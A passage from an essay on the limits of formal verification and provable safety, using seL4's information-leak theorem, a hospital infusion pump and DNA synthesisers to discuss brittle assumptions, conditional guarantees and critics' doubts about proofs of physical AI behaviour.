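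Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right to want a checker that can withstand a very capable adversary. But secure hardware does not protect against bugs in the software around the verifier, because it runs that software exactly as written.

### When one assumption turns out to be false

Murray and van Oorschot call proof a brittle form of assurance. A small change to a program can invalidate much of the reasoning, and it is hard to judge what a proof is still worth when one assumption is false. For example, seL4's theorem about information leaks assumes that the system has switched off device interrupts. Someone who needs interrupts might care only that programs' memory stays separate. A weaker theorem about memory may well be implicit in the proof, but nobody had stated or proved it.

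Such assumptions can also be very hard to see. The 2013 paper on that theorem warned that the proof might miss a leak through some part of a processor that seL4 never reads. Within a month of writing this, the team learned that seL4 had such a leak on the processor for which they had verified it. One program could signal to another through a small piece of processor state that seL4 failed to clear when switching between them. The theorem was still valid because the model did not include that state. Even the explicit part of a theorem takes effort to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

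Murray and van Oorschot ask whether a proof's value disappears entirely when one assumption in a long list fails. They expect not, but know of no way to measure what remains. For the pump, part of the answer depends on how the hospital words the theorem. Suppose it reads "if the syringe is 20 mm wide, the dose is at most *L*". If a nurse fits a 22 mm syringe, the theorem guarantees nothing. The hospital could instead ask for a proof that, for any width *w* in millimetres, the dose is at most

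*L* × (*w*/20)².

With the 22 mm syringe, this still guarantees that the dose is at most 1.21 *L*. Proving it takes little extra work, and the hospital can see from it how much a mistake matters. This works better for quantities such as widths and motor speeds than for assumptions such as "nobody has tampered with the chip", where there is no small deviation to measure.

Murray and van Oorschot also warn that people may change a system to make the proof possible. Engineers might remove the button that lets a nurse give a quick extra dose because it complicates the certificate. Nurses might raise the pump's rate instead and forget to lower it, so the simpler pump could cause more overdoses despite having a better proof.

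### Guarantees about the physical world

Some critics object that no proof can be about a physical device. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks that some papers claim far too much for it. Even when a verifier is combined with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound.

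Others go further and expect no strong guarantees about the physical behaviour of AI systems in the near future. They point out that when engineers verified software for landing a rover on Mars, the result covered errors in the program but not whether the rover would land safely. Predicting whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people might require simulating a human body for years, and nobody can collect the data needed to start. An outsider would also need inspections to confirm that a machine is the one described in the proof.

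Defenders of provable safety reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they never have to analyse arbitrary ones. For example, a biosafety board can approve a list of safe DNA sequences, so that a DNA synthesiser does not have to predict which sequences are harmful. The proof then has to show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. Some physical guarantees also need no detailed simulation. Conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can swing, however long it keeps moving.

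This reply works well for the pump. Conservation of volume means that the pump cannot deliver more than the syringe holds. If the pharmacy never fills a syringe with more than a safe total dose, no fault in the controller, its chip or its certificate can cause an overdose from one syringe. This guarantee is stronger than the certificate's and does not depend on a proof checker.

But the reply also narrows the claim. The proof about the synthesiser does not show that its products are harmless, which depends on the board's judgment. The small syringe protects the patient only if the pharmacy fills it correctly and nurses do not replace it too soon. For an AI system that gives advice or negotiates with people, it is hard to think of a list or conserved quantity that would rule out most of the harm. The critics' case is therefore strongest against the broadest proposals and weakest against those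 for locks, pumps and synthesisers.

### What a conditional guarantee rules out

A guarantee that holds only if the hardware works is still useful if the hospital knows what it excludes and can deal with those risks in other ways. Random hardware faults are among the easier risks to deal with, because the hospital can use two or three servers and a separate cut-off on the pump.

Testing gives a conditional guarantee too, but its condition is much less likely to hold. Murray and van Oorschot observe that random testing supports a conclusion about software in use only if the software never reaches an untested state. A controller that stores just four 32-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible states. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. The certificate covers every state, including the case in which an alarm, an air bubble and a syringe change happen in the same second.

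The certificate rules out an overdose caused by the controller's design alone, provided the checker was right and the specification forbids that overdose. It does not cover an overdose caused by a wrong syringe, a second pump or a defective chip. If the pump overdoses a patient, at least one assumption in the tree failed. Investigators can test the chip, measure the syringe, compare the program's hash with the signed one, and recheck the certificate with a newer kernel. If these checks find no fault, they should look hardest at the specification and at whatever the world model leaves out.
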